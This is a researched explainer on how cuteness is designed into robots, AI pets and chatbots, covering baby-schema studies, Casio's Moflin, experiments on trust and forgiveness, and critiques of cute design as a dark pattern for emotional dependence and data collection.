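# Cute design in AI and interfaces: persuasion, manipulation and emotional dependence

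## What is cuteness, and how is it built into machines?

Cuteness is the quality of looking, sounding or acting in a way that makes people feel tender and want to approach or protect. Babies and puppies have it, and so do many manufactured things, from cartoon mice to cars. Designers of robots, chatbots, apps and toys use it on purpose, because people warm to a cute machine and want to look after it. AI pets are the plainest examples. They are robots, plush toys or on-screen creatures that use artificial intelligence to behave like an animal in need of care. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) covers Sharp's talking robot Poketomo, Casio's furry Moflin, Yukai Engineering's Mirumi and Sony's robot dog Aibo. It gives a forecast of $7.37 billion for the global market for such robots by 2032, more than double the forecast for 2025. Critics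 worry that a company can profit from a person's tenderness towards a machine, and that the person may be worse off as a result.

### The baby schema

The scientific study of cuteness starts with Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian biologist who studied animal behaviour. In 1943 he proposed that certain bodily features of small children trigger the urge to care for them, and he called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates the original German list: a large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and elastic surface, and chubby cheeks. A later version adds clumsy movement.

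Lorenz thought of the schema as an "innate releaser", which in the ethology of the time meant a stimulus that sets off a built-in pattern of behaviour. A thing does not have to be young to fit the schema. Lorenz's drawing sets the heads of a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese and a robin beside those of a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole, and all of them except the child are adults. The fit depends on how many of the features a thing has and how strongly it has them, so a doll or a robot can qualify.

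Lorenz worked by eye, and early tests of the idea used line drawings. *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) reports the first experiment that altered photographs of real infants. The researchers measured 40 infant faces to find the average face width, forehead height, and size of eyes, nose and mouth. For each of 17 infants, they then made one version with more baby schema (rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes, smaller nose and mouth) and one with less, and kept an unaltered version for comparison. They kept every measurement within two standard deviations of the average, so the faces still looked natural.

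The researchers recruited 122 students and split them into two groups. One group rated how cute each infant was on a five-point scale, and the other rated how much they would like to take care of it. Each face stayed on the screen for four seconds. After exclusions, mainly for drug use or psychiatric medication, 62 students remained in the cuteness group and 44 in the caretaking group. Both groups gave their highest average ratings to the faces with more baby schema and their lowest to those with less.

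Women and men agreed about how cute the infants were but differed in how much they wanted to care for them. Both were less inclined to care for infants with reduced baby schema than for unaltered ones. Enhanced baby schema increased the wish to care among women but had no detectable effect among men. The experiment is good evidence that facial proportions affect what people feel and say they want, but it did not measure actual caregiving.

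Designers can go well beyond two standard deviations, and they might do so to create a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated imitation that draws a stronger response than the natural thing. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a red knitting needle with white bands than at an accurate model of the parent's head. Some songbirds preferred a huge polka-dotted dummy egg to their own, though they kept sliding off it. By analogy, a robot with eyes larger than any infant's might draw more tenderness than an infant does.

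That last step is an analogy, and the nearest evidence concerns cars. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, enlarged the headlights and changed other features of car fronts to match the baby schema, then showed them to 57 people while recording the activity of their facial muscles. The baby-faced cars drew warmer responses than the originals, and the effect held when people saw them a second time. So the response extends to objects with no body and no needs, but the experiment doesn't show whether an object can draw a stronger response than a real baby.

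The theory behind this is somewhat inconsistent. Kawaguchi and Waller point out that some researchers use "baby schema" to mean any infant face, as opposed to an adult one, while others mean a scale on which any face, young or old, can score high or low. The usual modern description includes a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz never listed, and leaves out the body, skin and movement, which matter a lot for a plush robot. Several studies have found that eye size alone predicts cuteness poorly. In one set of measurements, kittens had slightly smaller eyes relative to the width of their faces than adult cats did.

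Adults do respond to baby schema, but whether the response is innate is also unsettled. Children aged three to six look longer at faces with more baby schema, but by then they have had years of picture books and toys. Infants of three and a half and six months look longer at adults than at other infants. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that tests whether these facial features win a young animal more care from its own species, and they think sensitivity to them may be unique to humans. Talk of cute robots "hijacking an instinct" therefore goes further than the evidence.

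### Kawaii, whimsy and being moved

Infant features do not account for everything people find cute. The Japanese word *kawaii*, usually translated as "cute", also applies to sweets, accessories and pastel colours. Ihara and Nittono (2025), in *Effects of Perceiving Kawaii/Cuteness on Subjective, Behavioral, and Physiological Responses*, cite a survey in which people judged hearts, smiles and accessories to be kawaii but not childlike. According to the review *Kawaii Computing* (Wang and Seaborn, 2024), the word can also suggest charm and sometimes pity, and being with others can strengthen the feeling.

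The Japanese adjective *kawaii* can describe either an object or the feeling of the person looking at it, whereas English "cute" describes only the object. Experimenters increasingly distinguish between the object's features and the viewer's response. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (2026), a paper on names, faces and AI avatars, treats infant-like features as the cue and perceived cuteness as the response. This distinction is useful because some people may not respond to the same cue.

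Marketing researchers also study whimsical cuteness, which is playful and quirky and does not depend on infant features or helplessness. Nenkov and Scott introduced the term in 2014, and their experiments used products such as a stapler and an ice-cream scoop. Ihara and Nittono find the definition vague. Of the 86 papers in their review, 75 used material related to the baby schema and 12 used whimsical cuteness. The interpretation of whimsical cuteness differed in each of the 12, and some represented the whole category with a single character or one short sentence. Research on cuteness is therefore mostly about babies and young animals, and less is known about the jokey mascots and bouncing icons used in many apps.

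Cute things can also move people emotionally. In an experiment by Steinnes and colleagues that the review describes, people who watched videos of cute animals, such as rabbits and kittens, reported more warmth in the chest and more tearfulness than people who watched less appealing ones, such as anglerfish and octopuses. The researchers call this emotion *kama muta* (Sanskrit for "moved by love"), a sudden sense of closeness that makes people want to care for others. Some people also feel an urge to pinch or squeeze a cute creature, which psychologists call cute aggression. It is unclear whether tenderness, kama muta and cute aggression are one emotion or several. Ihara and Nittono also observe that research has focused on the benefits of cuteness and has not examined its harms enough.

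### How designers make a machine cute

Researchers have studied shape the most. Among the 69 papers that Wang reviewed, several found that people judge round and small machines more kawaii. One explanation is that a small thing puts less physical pressure on the people near it. Colour also helps make machines cute. Twelve of the papers dealt with movement and eight with sound, such as the voices of robots and game characters. Only one dealt with text, but Ihara and Nittono describe experiments in which emoji and turns of phrase made a chatbot with no body cute.

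Clumsy movement, such as a wobble or a failed attempt, suggests a creature that has not yet learned to control its limbs, and a designer can use it to make a mechanical limitation look like youth. Neediness goes further, because it gives the user something to do. A device that appears lonely or distressed, and settles when someone strokes it, puts its owner in the role of a carer.

Growth over time is the slowest of these channels. The machine starts out simple and becomes more expressive as its owner spends time with it. In May 2026, Colin Angle, the former head of the robot vacuum company iRobot, unveiled a prototype of one such machine, a furry robot called the Familiar. Banino (2026) explains in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that its personality develops as the relationship with its owner deepens. Angle spoke of "machines that can build and sustain human connection".

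People respond to a cute face within seconds, but a machine's neediness and growth affect them over days or weeks. Researchers therefore cannot learn much about these traits from experiments with photographs, although the traits may matter more for attachment than big eyes do.

None of these channels requires a machine to resemble a person. Cuteness is different from anthropomorphism, which means treating a thing as if it had a human mind, feelings or intentions. A realistic android of a middle-aged adult would be humanlike but not cute, and the baby-faced cars were cute without a humanlike body. Findings on how the two relate in robots are mixed. Wang cites one study that describes kawaii robots as having manga eyes and little resemblance to humans, and others in which humanlike and animal-like robots came out as the most kawaii.

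In practice, cuteness and anthropomorphism often occur together, since a needy robot has little influence on an owner who does not think it can feel neglected. But they are different causes. If people confide in a chatbot with a fluent, adult, humanlike manner, that is evidence about the effect of humanlike conversation. To show what cuteness adds, a study would have to compare a cute and a plain version of the same machine.

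### Moflin, cue by cue

Moflin, a palm-sized furry robot from the Japanese electronics company Casio, combines nearly all of these channels. It went on sale in Japan in November 2024 and in Britain and the United States in autumn 2025, at a US price of $429, according to Casio. A pink version followed in October 2026, under the headline *Comfort now comes in pink*.

In Casio's *A Decade-Long Journey Behind "Moflin"*, the planner Erina Ichikawa recalls wanting a companion that would support women in their late twenties and early thirties through worries about careers and relationships. A separate team under the engineer Wataru Nimura was trying to reproduce the charm of small animals in machinery. Casio says the project went from a "bundle of functions" to a "bundle of emotions" when the two teams merged.

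Moflin's body is small and round. Popular Science's *Casio thinks an AI-powered furball can replace your pet* compares it to a rabbit without ears and calls its eyes dull and beady. Moflin relies on roundness, smallness and softness to look cute, without the large eyes that most people would name first as a cute feature. PriceShop, a shopping site and not a strong source on Casio's reasoning, reports that the company avoided the look of any particular animal so that buyers would not expect a dog or a cat.

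Nimura's team added the fur to make the prototype more like a living creature, and it also encourages stroking. Early prototypes could grasp food and twist their spines, but every extra joint made the device bigger, so the engineers kept the few movements that best suggested life. The finished robot wriggles on the spot and does not really walk. Whether or not Casio intended it, this makes Moflin look helpless, and an owner who wants its company has to pick it up. It makes small animal-like sounds instead of speaking, which also suggests a living creature.

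Casio's pet robot Moflin is designed to start out clumsy and develop on a timetable. Casio promises "immature movements" and limited emotions on day 1, the beginning of attachment on day 25, and a clear range of emotions by day 50. The early awkwardness makes the robot seem newborn, while the later changes let the owner feel responsible for how it turned out and provide a reason to keep using it after the first fortnight. The software learns to recognise its owner's voice and handling and, according to designboom's *casio's AI pet robot moflin gets emotionally attached with owners*, reserves certain gestures and sounds for that person, which can make the owner feel chosen.

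Casio's Moflin robot seems needy when its owner gives it too little attention. Attention makes it happier and calmer, while neglect can leave it "stressed and anxious", according to T3's *Casio has made a robot guinea pig*. Its mood shows more in a phone app than in whimpering, so the cue is fairly gentle. Casio also tells owners that Moflin "dislikes" lying on its back and asks them to treat it kindly. These details appeal to owners' sense of responsibility, and perhaps to some owners' guilt.

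Casio's wording and design make the robot seem like a living animal even when it needs charging or repair. The robot has no visible charging port and recharges in a small bed for about three and a half hours. A paid membership covers repairs, which Casio calls "hospitalization", a word that makes owners more likely to worry about a pet than to be annoyed at a gadget that needs service.

Casio describes its robots inconsistently. On one page, it tells buyers that the robots "grow attached to you". On another, it says more accurately that the emotional AI is "designed to mimic lifelike expressions of bonding and affection". Ichikawa hopes that Moflin will become "an irreplaceable presence in everyone's lives". All this material comes from the manufacturer, shops and the press, so it is evidence of what the cues are for but hardly any evidence of how they affect owners.

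### From cue to harm

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with something a person finds irreplaceable, and it may be harmless or good for them. Emotional dependence is attachment that a person cannot easily loosen and that damages their wellbeing, relationships or control over use. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into doing things they did not intend and that benefit the company. By this definition, a machine's soft coat is not a dark pattern, but a virtual pet that sobs whenever its owner tries to cancel a subscription probably is, though theorists disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

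The worry about cute machines amounts to a causal chain:

cue → feeling → attachment → changed behaviour → harm

Cute design could harm users through a series of steps. A designer adds a cue, such as a round body or a plaintive squeak, that makes the user feel tender. Repeated tenderness grows into attachment, and the attached user shares more, pays more or stays longer, and ends up worse off. Each step needs its own evidence, since one can happen without leading to the next. Many people find a robot adorable for an afternoon and then forget about it. Others become attached, spend more time with the machine, and are glad they did. A passing rush of tenderness can also lead someone to buy a toy they never become attached to.

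The experiments on infant faces and car fronts support the step from cue to feeling. Much of the research on the later steps concerns emotional design in general, including companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants and need not be cute. Applying those findings to a robot like Moflin is an inference, and it is weaker the more the effect came from something other than tenderness, such as conversation.

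## Does cuteness change how people judge and treat a machine?

People feel warmer towards a cute machine than a plain one, say they would like to look after it, and tend to forgive its smaller mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether people also trust it more. Most of the evidence comes from short encounters with pictures or imagined situations, so it is more useful for understanding first impressions than living with a robot.

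### The wish to look after a robot

Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The 'Aww' Factor*, collected reactions to photographs of 251 robots. The pictures came from the ABOT database, a standard collection of robots with humanlike features that includes a score for how human each one looks. Each participant rated one of five sets of 50 or 51 pictures. In one survey, 156 people rated each robot's cuteness from 1 to 7 and how strongly it made them feel nine emotions, such as delight, sympathy, irritation and distress. In a second survey, 152 other people rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it.

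The researchers then averaged the scores for each robot and calculated correlations, which run from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the two rise together). Cuteness had a correlation of 0.94 with positive feelings, 0.77 with the wish to care and −0.77 with negative feelings. Robots that looked younger were rated cuter, as the baby schema would predict, with a correlation of −0.64 between cuteness and apparent age. Robots with a face were rated slightly cuter (0.24).

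How human a robot looked had no detectable relation to its cuteness (−0.10). This supports treating cuteness and anthropomorphism as separate, at least in a machine's appearance. But participants who were more inclined to anthropomorphize machines, by crediting them with minds or intentions, found the robots cuter and were keener to care for them. The database contains mainly robots with human features, so the result may not hold for furry animal robots such as Moflin.

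Perugia's team also asked whether people want to care for cute robots because cute robots make them feel good. They used a mediation model, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that does not. Each extra point of cuteness went with 0.62 of a point more wish to care, and the model divides that figure as follows:

- 0.27 ran through stronger positive feelings. A point of cuteness went with 0.56 more positive feeling, a point of positive feeling went with 0.49 more wish to care, and 0.56 × 0.49 ≈ 0.27.
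- 0.14 ran through weaker negative feelings, by the same multiplication: −0.43 × −0.32 ≈ 0.14.
- 0.21 ran through neither.

On these figures, about two-thirds of the link between cuteness and care passes through emotion. But this estimate depends on the assumption that cuteness comes first and feelings follow, which the data cannot confirm. Someone who already likes a robot may call it cute for that reason. The model has just enough adjustable numbers to fit any set of correlations perfectly, so a good fit would not be evidence for it, and a version with some of the causal directions reversed could fit equally well.

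No one changed how cute a robot was, either. The cuter robots may also have been smaller, newer or in friendlier poses, and any of these could have made people like them. The same people rated cuteness and emotion within moments of each other, and asking "How cute is this robot?" is close to asking how delighted someone is with it. The ratings of the wish to care are stronger evidence in this respect because they came from different people, so one participant's good mood cannot explain the correlation of 0.77.

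Averaging raises a further problem. Individuals agreed poorly about which robots were cute. The reliability of one person's rating was only 0.225, where 1 would be perfect, while the reliability of a group's average was 0.899. A standard formula predicts this jump. With about 31 raters for each robot, it gives

(31 × 0.225) / (1 + 30 × 0.225) ≈ 0.90

Correlations between averages are usually much higher than correlations between individual answers, because averaging cancels out differences between people. The 0.94 correlation means that the robots most people find cute are also the robots most people feel good about, but it is a poor guide to how strongly any one buyer will react. The link between cuteness and emotion also appeared in individual answers, so averaging did not create it. The researchers could not check this for the wish to care, because nobody rated both cuteness and the wish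 to care.

Women and men did not differ in how much they wanted to care for the robots, whereas Glocker and colleagues had found that enhanced baby schema in infants' faces affected women more than men. Women rated the robots as cuter, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for women's higher scores on a questionnaire about concern for others. Older participants wanted to care for the robots somewhat more than younger ones did.

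### What people do with a cute robot in their hands

How people treat a robot is better evidence than whether they say they would protect it. In an experiment that Perugia and colleagues describe, Feng and colleagues (2025) filmed people handling robots and counted what they did. Each participant spent one minute with each of five faceless robotic plush toys, which differed in how babylike their bodies were and in whether they had an infant's voice. A babylike body and voice led to more caregiving and less unsupportive behaviour. Further realism added less to the effect, so a designer may get most of it from a rough likeness.

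This was the only direct study of robot cuteness and caregiving that Perugia's team knew of. It is better evidence of cause than the photographs because the experimenters varied the toys. It also shows that a robot does not need big eyes, or any eyes, to draw care. But the more babylike toys were also more humanlike, so the experiment does not separate the effect of cuteness from that of anthropomorphism. Some participants may also have cradled the toys because that is how people hold something shaped like a baby, especially in front of a camera.

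People with dementia treated a similar robot tenderly. In *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence*, participants spent five minutes with a robot baby, either a faceless one called HIRO or one with a face. They stroked it, sang to it, kissed it and rocked it, and some told it not to cry. Two people with the faceless version remarked that it had no eyes or mouth, but they still interacted with it. Every participant had a babylike robot, so the sessions don't show how much of this tenderness a machine that didn't resemble a baby would have received.

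### Trust in a baby-faced robot

Psychologists have long found that people see baby-faced adults as more honest than others, and several teams have tested whether the same holds for robots. Chen and Jia (2023), as summarised by Perugia and colleagues, altered pictures of five existing robots to make their faces more or less babylike. People rated the more babylike faces as cuter and more trustworthy, though the gain in trust was small. The most babylike versions averaged 4.82 for trust and the least babylike 4.68. One robot, Flobi, which was already modelled on a little girl, lost trust when the researchers made it more babylike. Chen and Jia suspected that exaggerating babylike features becomes unsettling when a face already looks much like that of a real person or animal.

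In an experiment with 270 people, Song, Luximon and Luximon (2021) also found more trust in robots with babylike features such as large eyes (*The effect of facial features on facial anthropomorphic trustworthiness in social robots*). In *When trustworthiness meets face*, 211 people each saw one of six robot designs. They trusted a robot more if its eyes were round rather than narrow, and if its mouth was neutral or upturned rather than downturned. Berque and colleagues (2021), however, found that people judged virtual robots with baby schema to be cuter, more approachable and less intimidating than others, but no more trustworthy.

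Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, used a physical robot instead of pictures. The robot was a Furhat, a humanlike head with a face projected onto a mask from behind, so the experimenters could change the face in seconds. They made eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Each of 32 participants at the University of Sheffield scored all eight faces on five statements, such as "I can trust the robot" and "The robot is deceptive".

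The participants also played a trust game, in which a player decides how many of their tokens to give a partner. The tokens multiply on the way, and the partner decides how many to give back, so a player who gives more takes a bigger risk on the partner's goodwill. Barrow and Moore counted the tokens people gave each face. They never told participants what the robot had returned, since a generous or mean response from one face could have affected the next decision. The stakes were low, as the reward for taking part was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers.

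Round eyes raised trust on both measures. On the seven-point scale they averaged about 4.3, against 3.7 for narrow eyes, and people also risked more tokens on them. Large eyes made no overall difference to the ratings or the game. The averages conceal two opposite effects in the ratings:

| Eye shape | Large eyes | Small eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 4.15 | 4.47 |
| Narrow | 3.94 | 3.56 |

Participants trusted small round eyes more than large round ones, but large narrow eyes more than small narrow ones. In interviews, some called the large eyes "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The mask limited how far Barrow and Moore could move the features, and they think they may have made the eyes too big for the face. The experiment therefore does not refute Song's result, but it does show that a designer cannot count on gaining trust just by enlarging a robot's eyes.

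Barrow and Moore's experiment is evidence about eye shape, and only indirectly about cuteness, because they did not ask how cute the faces were. People might prefer round eyes because narrow ones can seem suspicious or angry, particularly under thick brows, without thinking of babies.

### Kind but not very capable

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "trust", which covers both believing that someone means well and believing that they know what they are doing. Psychologists call these two judgments warmth and competence. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* reviews earlier research which found that people see baby-faced adults as friendlier and less threatening, but also as less competent and less suited to leadership. A cute machine could gain one kind of trust and lose the other, with little change in its overall trust score.

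Several findings fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues (2024) tested robots in service jobs and found that people were more willing to interact with cute ones because they expected to enjoy the service more. Perugia and colleagues add that this held for entertainment and friendly conversation but not for financial advice or car repairs. Ihara and Nittono's review describes another experiment, in which people preferred a cute AI app for emotional tasks and a plainer one for tasks that required knowledge. The review also describes a podcast experiment in which a cute voice made the presenter seem more attractive but did not affect how expert she seemed or whether people intended to keep listening.

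Cuteness may therefore matter more when people want company from a machine than when they want an answer. Maeiro and colleagues (2025), cited by Perugia's team, studied service robots in the travel industry and found that cuteness attracted people's interest at first, but usefulness, not cuteness, led them to accept the robot. This limits the danger in some settings, since few people seem ready to take financial advice from a machine just because it looks cute. The finding is less reassuring for AI pets and companions, which are sold for their warmth and have no task at which they could visibly fail.

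Designers can to some extent choose which impression they create. *Cuteness conquest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to brands on social media. Babylike cuteness worked better for brands that people already saw as warm, and whimsical cuteness worked better for brands they saw as competent. Matching the cuteness to the brand in this way strengthened people's sense of a personal relationship with it, especially among those who felt socially excluded. This suggests that a bank that people see as competent might do better with a joking chatbot than a babyish one, but the experiments tested brands, not machines.

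Cuteness also affects what people expect a machine to do when lives are at stake. In *Baby-schema-related cues*, Zhicong Zhang and Xiuge Liu gave 858 Chinese students the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The students said what they would do themselves and estimated how likely another decision-maker was to divert the trolley.

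In Zhang and Liu's first experiment, 205 students (after exclusions) judged whether a track worker would sacrifice one person to save five. The worker was called either Liu Guo or Liu Guoguo; doubling a syllable makes a Chinese name sound childlike. The students thought Liu Guoguo was less likely to make the sacrifice, by an estimated 5 to 15 percentage points. A second experiment found the same pattern with baby-faced and mature-faced people, and a third with cute and less cute AI avatars.

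The students may have thought the cute avatars were too gentle to kill or too passive to act, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the students judged how a system would make decisions from a picture that its designers could change without changing the software. Of all the effects in this research, this comes closest to a plain error of judgement. However, the machine was imaginary, and nobody has shown that the effect leads people to hand over real decisions.

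### Forgiving a machine that fails

Assistants and chatbots often misunderstand requests, and companies want customers to tolerate this. In *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow*, Lv and colleagues (2021) ran laboratory experiments on AI assistants for tourism and hospitality and varied how cute their appearance, voice and language were. According to Ihara and Nittono, the cute assistants made people feel more tender, and people were more tolerant when they failed.

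The cute assistants also lowered people's expectations of good service, which may be another reason people forgave them. Someone who expects little from an assistant with a squeaky voice has less to be disappointed about, whether or not they feel tenderness towards it. This would be less worrying than forgiveness out of tenderness, because a customer with low expectations has in a sense already allowed for a poor product. Tenderness can excuse a failure regardless of how good the product is. Ihara and Nittono do not report how much low expectations and tenderness each contributed.

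The forgiveness disappeared when the failure was serious and when people were short of time. Zhang and colleagues (2022), whose work Ihara and Nittono also describe, found a similar limit with text chatbots. They asked people to imagine that an online order had arrived late, then showed them chatbot replies that were either neutral or used wording and emoji to seem babyish or whimsical. Both cute styles reduced negative feelings about the delay. Both worked less well when the failure was more severe, and the whimsical style lost more of its effect.

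Within a single experiment, people who felt anxious about technology responded better to the whimsical style, while others responded better to the babyish one. Hu and Pan (2024) found the whimsical style most effective overall when a voice assistant failed, followed by babyish replies and then literal ones. This seems to conflict with Zhang's results, but the two teams may have meant different things by "whimsical".

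Huo and colleagues (2025) found that a vivid, lifelike voice led customers to expect more of a robot and so to judge its failures more harshly, but this penalty was smaller when the robot looked cute. The general pattern, that cuteness softens a minor annoyance but does little once something important has gone wrong, is plausible. But the experiments mostly measured reactions to a single failure, so they do not show whether someone who lives with a charming but unreliable device will go on excusing it for months.

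People may also be more forgiving of the company behind a product when its logo is cute. According to Ihara and Nittono, Septianto and Kwon (2022) invented companies that had raised prices by 300% or refused to pay staff for overtime, and people were less inclined to punish those with cute logos. One experiment also let participants punish the company by cheating in the online study to collect extra money at its expense. They cheated less when the logo was cute. When the company had offended repeatedly, the logo no longer affected cheating and had a weaker effect on the stated wish to punish.

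That experiment tested logos, so applying it to the maker of a cute robot is an inference. Other results make it hard to conclude that cuteness makes people lenient in general. Zhang and Ye (2023) found that people who had just seen cute pictures judged cheating and similar misconduct more harshly than people who had seen neutral ones. The *Baby-schema-related cues* paper cites research in which a chatbot's cute language made consumers behave less ethically, apparently because it made them think better of themselves. In Septianto and Kwon's study, people seem to have been more lenient towards the owner of the cute logo, not towards wrongdoing in general.

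### Advice and warnings

Lin and colleagues (2021) compared a very cute virtual salesperson, a less cute one and no figure at all. Ihara and Nittono report that the salesperson's cuteness affected neither people's trust in it nor their willingness to follow its recommendations. When recommendations were mismatched, the less cute figure, rather than the very cute one, limited the fall in people's satisfaction with the relationship. This is the reverse of what the experiments on forgiveness would suggest. It is only one experiment, but it counts against the idea that cuteness lowers people's guard and makes them more likely to follow advice.

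Cuteness is more worrying in warnings. Xiang and Park (2023) showed people health warnings about a virus, illustrated with the virus as a cartoon character. When the character was cute, people thought the risk was lower and were less willing to follow the advice. But in a further experiment, the cute virus made people more willing to comply when it was paired with the slogan "Let's crush it!" The researchers argue that the cute virus provoked cute aggression, and that the aggressive slogan suited this feeling.

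In Xiang and Park's study, the cute character was itself the danger. A cute robot that warns its owner about a gas leak is different, because the owner may like the robot and still fear the gas. The closer parallel is a device that poses a risk itself, such as one with a camera, but looks too cute to be dangerous. The experiment makes it reasonable to worry that people would underestimate the risk of such a device, but it did not test one.

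Some experiments suggest that cuteness makes people more careful, and it does not seem to make them careless in general. Sherman and colleagues (2009) found that people performed better at a children's surgery game, which calls for a steady hand, after seeing pictures of puppies and kittens than after seeing pictures of adult dogs and cats. Nittono and colleagues (2012) repeated the result and found that people also did better at a visual search task. They explain this by proposing that the pictures narrowed people's attention. Other tests, of sustained attention and task switching, found no difference between young and adult animals.

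None of these experiments measured how closely people examined the cute thing itself, which is what matters when a buyer reads a robot's terms of service. Someone who handles things more carefully after seeing a kitten may still fail to question a kitten-shaped device. The experiments do rule out the simplest version of the worry, that tenderness makes people worse at everything.

### How good is the evidence?

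Ihara and Nittono's 2025 review gives the best overview of the field. They searched three databases and kept 86 papers, containing 176 experiments, in which researchers varied how cute something was. The field is young, with 56 of the papers dating from 2020 or later and 21 from 2024 alone. About a dozen of the 86 papers deal with robots, chatbots, AI assistants or other on-screen characters. The rest concern subjects such as infants, animals, packaging and advertisements.

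The review's tables mark whether each experiment found an effect, a partial effect or none, but the review does not pool effect sizes, so it does not show how much cuteness matters on average. A table full of positive results could reflect a strong influence, or a weak one combined with researchers and journals tending to publish experiments that worked. The many small or conditional effects in the studies of machines suggest caution.

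The evidence on machines is somewhat larger than Ihara and Nittono's review suggests, though still small. The review included only articles in English-language journals, so it would have missed the conference papers in which robotics researchers publish much of their work. It also excluded studies that only measured correlations, which would have ruled out a survey like that of Perugia and colleagues. Its last search was in December 2024, before Feng's experiment with plush toys appeared.

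Fewer studies measure behaviour than opinion. Only 28 of the 86 papers appear in the review's table of behavioural results, and many of those recorded how long people looked at a baby's face or how fast they pressed a key. None of the 28 measured behaviour towards a machine. In the experiments on cute assistants and service robots, people mostly said how they felt or what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, someone who says they would forgive a chatbot may still close the window and complain.

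Two studies from outside the review are exceptions, because they measured behaviour. Barrow and Moore counted the tokens people risked in a trust game, and Feng filmed people handling plush toys. Both results gave some support to the reported feelings, since people risked more on the round-eyed faces that they rated highly and gave more care to the more babylike toys. But the trust game had only 32 players, who were playing for a chance at a voucher, and people spent only a minute with each toy, so these studies are weak evidence of what cute design does to its users.

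The largest gap in this research is long-term exposure. Ihara and Nittono do not record how long people in the 176 experiments spent with the cute thing. In Perugia's first survey, participants answered ten questions about each of about 50 robots in roughly half an hour, or little more than half a minute per robot. HIRO's companions had five minutes. Casio's timetable for Moflin, by comparison, runs to 50 days.

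Short experiments could overstate or understate the effects of cuteness. Tenderness might fade with the novelty, or it might deepen with daily care and make people more forgiving than they were on the first day. Perugia and colleagues point to the commercial failure of Jibo, Kuri and Anki's robots, all of which were cute and appealing at first sight.

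## Do cute devices make people less careful with their privacy?

Media scholar Cherie Lacey and design researcher Catherine Caudwell, of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, studied Jibo and Kuri, two home robots that failed as products. In 2019 they made the influential argument that cuteness in home robots is a dark pattern, because it helps companies collect data that people might otherwise keep to themselves. Some evidence suggests that people see a cute robot as less intrusive than a mechanical-looking one, but whether they give it more of their data is much less certain.

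### Cuteness as a dark pattern

Lacey and Caudwell claim that cuteness favours short-term pleasure over long-term decisions, takes away some of the user's conscious agency, and produces an emotional response that companies can use to gather data.

One argument is that owners enjoy a cute robot from the moment they open the box, while any harm from putting a networked camera and microphone in the living room comes later. In an earlier article for The Conversation, Lacey and Caudwell pointed out that the information a robot has collected about a family may remain after the robot breaks or becomes obsolete.

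The claim about agency depends on people feeling tenderness before they deliberate. The same article uses Sherry Turkle's phrase about machines that push our "Darwinian buttons". It also cites Luke Stark, a digital media scholar, who argues that people who feel warmly towards a device become less conscious of the data on it, and so less uneasy. But someone who is charmed by a robot in the shop can still decide to turn off its camera at home.

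The claim about data is the most serious. RNZ's *Dr Cherie Lacey and Dr Catherine Caudwell* (2017), the page for a New Zealand radio interview, describes a "path of least resistance" along which people exchange personal data, "willingly or unknowingly", for intimacy and companionship. The difference matters because an owner who knowingly lets a robot record conversations in return for its company has made a bargain, perhaps a bad one, and only an owner who doesn't know the robot is recording has clearly fallen for a dark pattern.

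A cute robot's large eyes give its designer a place to hide a camera, which owners could then fail to notice. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) raises a similar worry, that a robot's eyes, voice and mouth may leave people unaware that it is recording them. That would apply to any robot with a face, cute or not.

The other feature is apparent weakness. Lacey and Caudwell noticed that the robots they studied all seemed "deliberately stunted or enfeebled". Some had no limbs, some could not speak and some could not move. An owner who has to help such a machine becomes its carer. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) summarises the argument that this gives the owner a false sense of authority and obscures the robot's influence. Although the owner can move the robot or put it away, the company decides what the software records and where the recordings go.

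Designers may have more innocent reasons for building a weak robot. Casio's engineers left joints out of Moflin to keep it small, and a robot with fewer motors is presumably cheaper. Lacey and Caudwell's claim that engineers could have built a home robot that did everything is hard to believe of a consumer product in 2017. Still, a helpless-looking robot could mislead its owner even if nobody intended it to.

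*Computers as Bad Social Actors* also points out that Lacey and Caudwell did not study users' experience. Later writers can make their argument sound more like a finding. For example, the 2024 review *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* cites them among work illustrating how companies can exploit trust to conceal data collection, leading to "unintended sensitive disclosures". Lacey and Caudwell give reasons to expect such disclosures but did not measure any.

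### Cameras with ears

Some companies put cute faces on devices sold openly as cameras. In *Cute Surveillance*, Sumner (2025) uses the title phrase for home monitoring that feels like entertainment or play. One example is the Aqara Camera Hub G3, which looks like a white kitten with small upright ears and droopy eyes. The ears are part of a detachable cover that comes free with the camera. Another is Ulo, an owl-shaped camera that went on sale briefly after a 2015 Kickstarter campaign. Its animated eyes move at random to make it seem alive, and owners can change the eyes' colour, shape and size.

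Sumner argues that these cameras' simple faces make them seem harmless, so people stop thinking about the stream of data behind them. Sumner also quotes Garfield Benjamin (2024), who wrote about Amazon's Ring cameras and coined the word "squeeveillance". To "squee" is to squeal with delight at something cute, and Benjamin argues that people who squee at a device also signal that they accept the surveillance system that comes with it. This adds a social element to Lacey and Caudwell's argument, since one person's delight can make a device seem acceptable to others.

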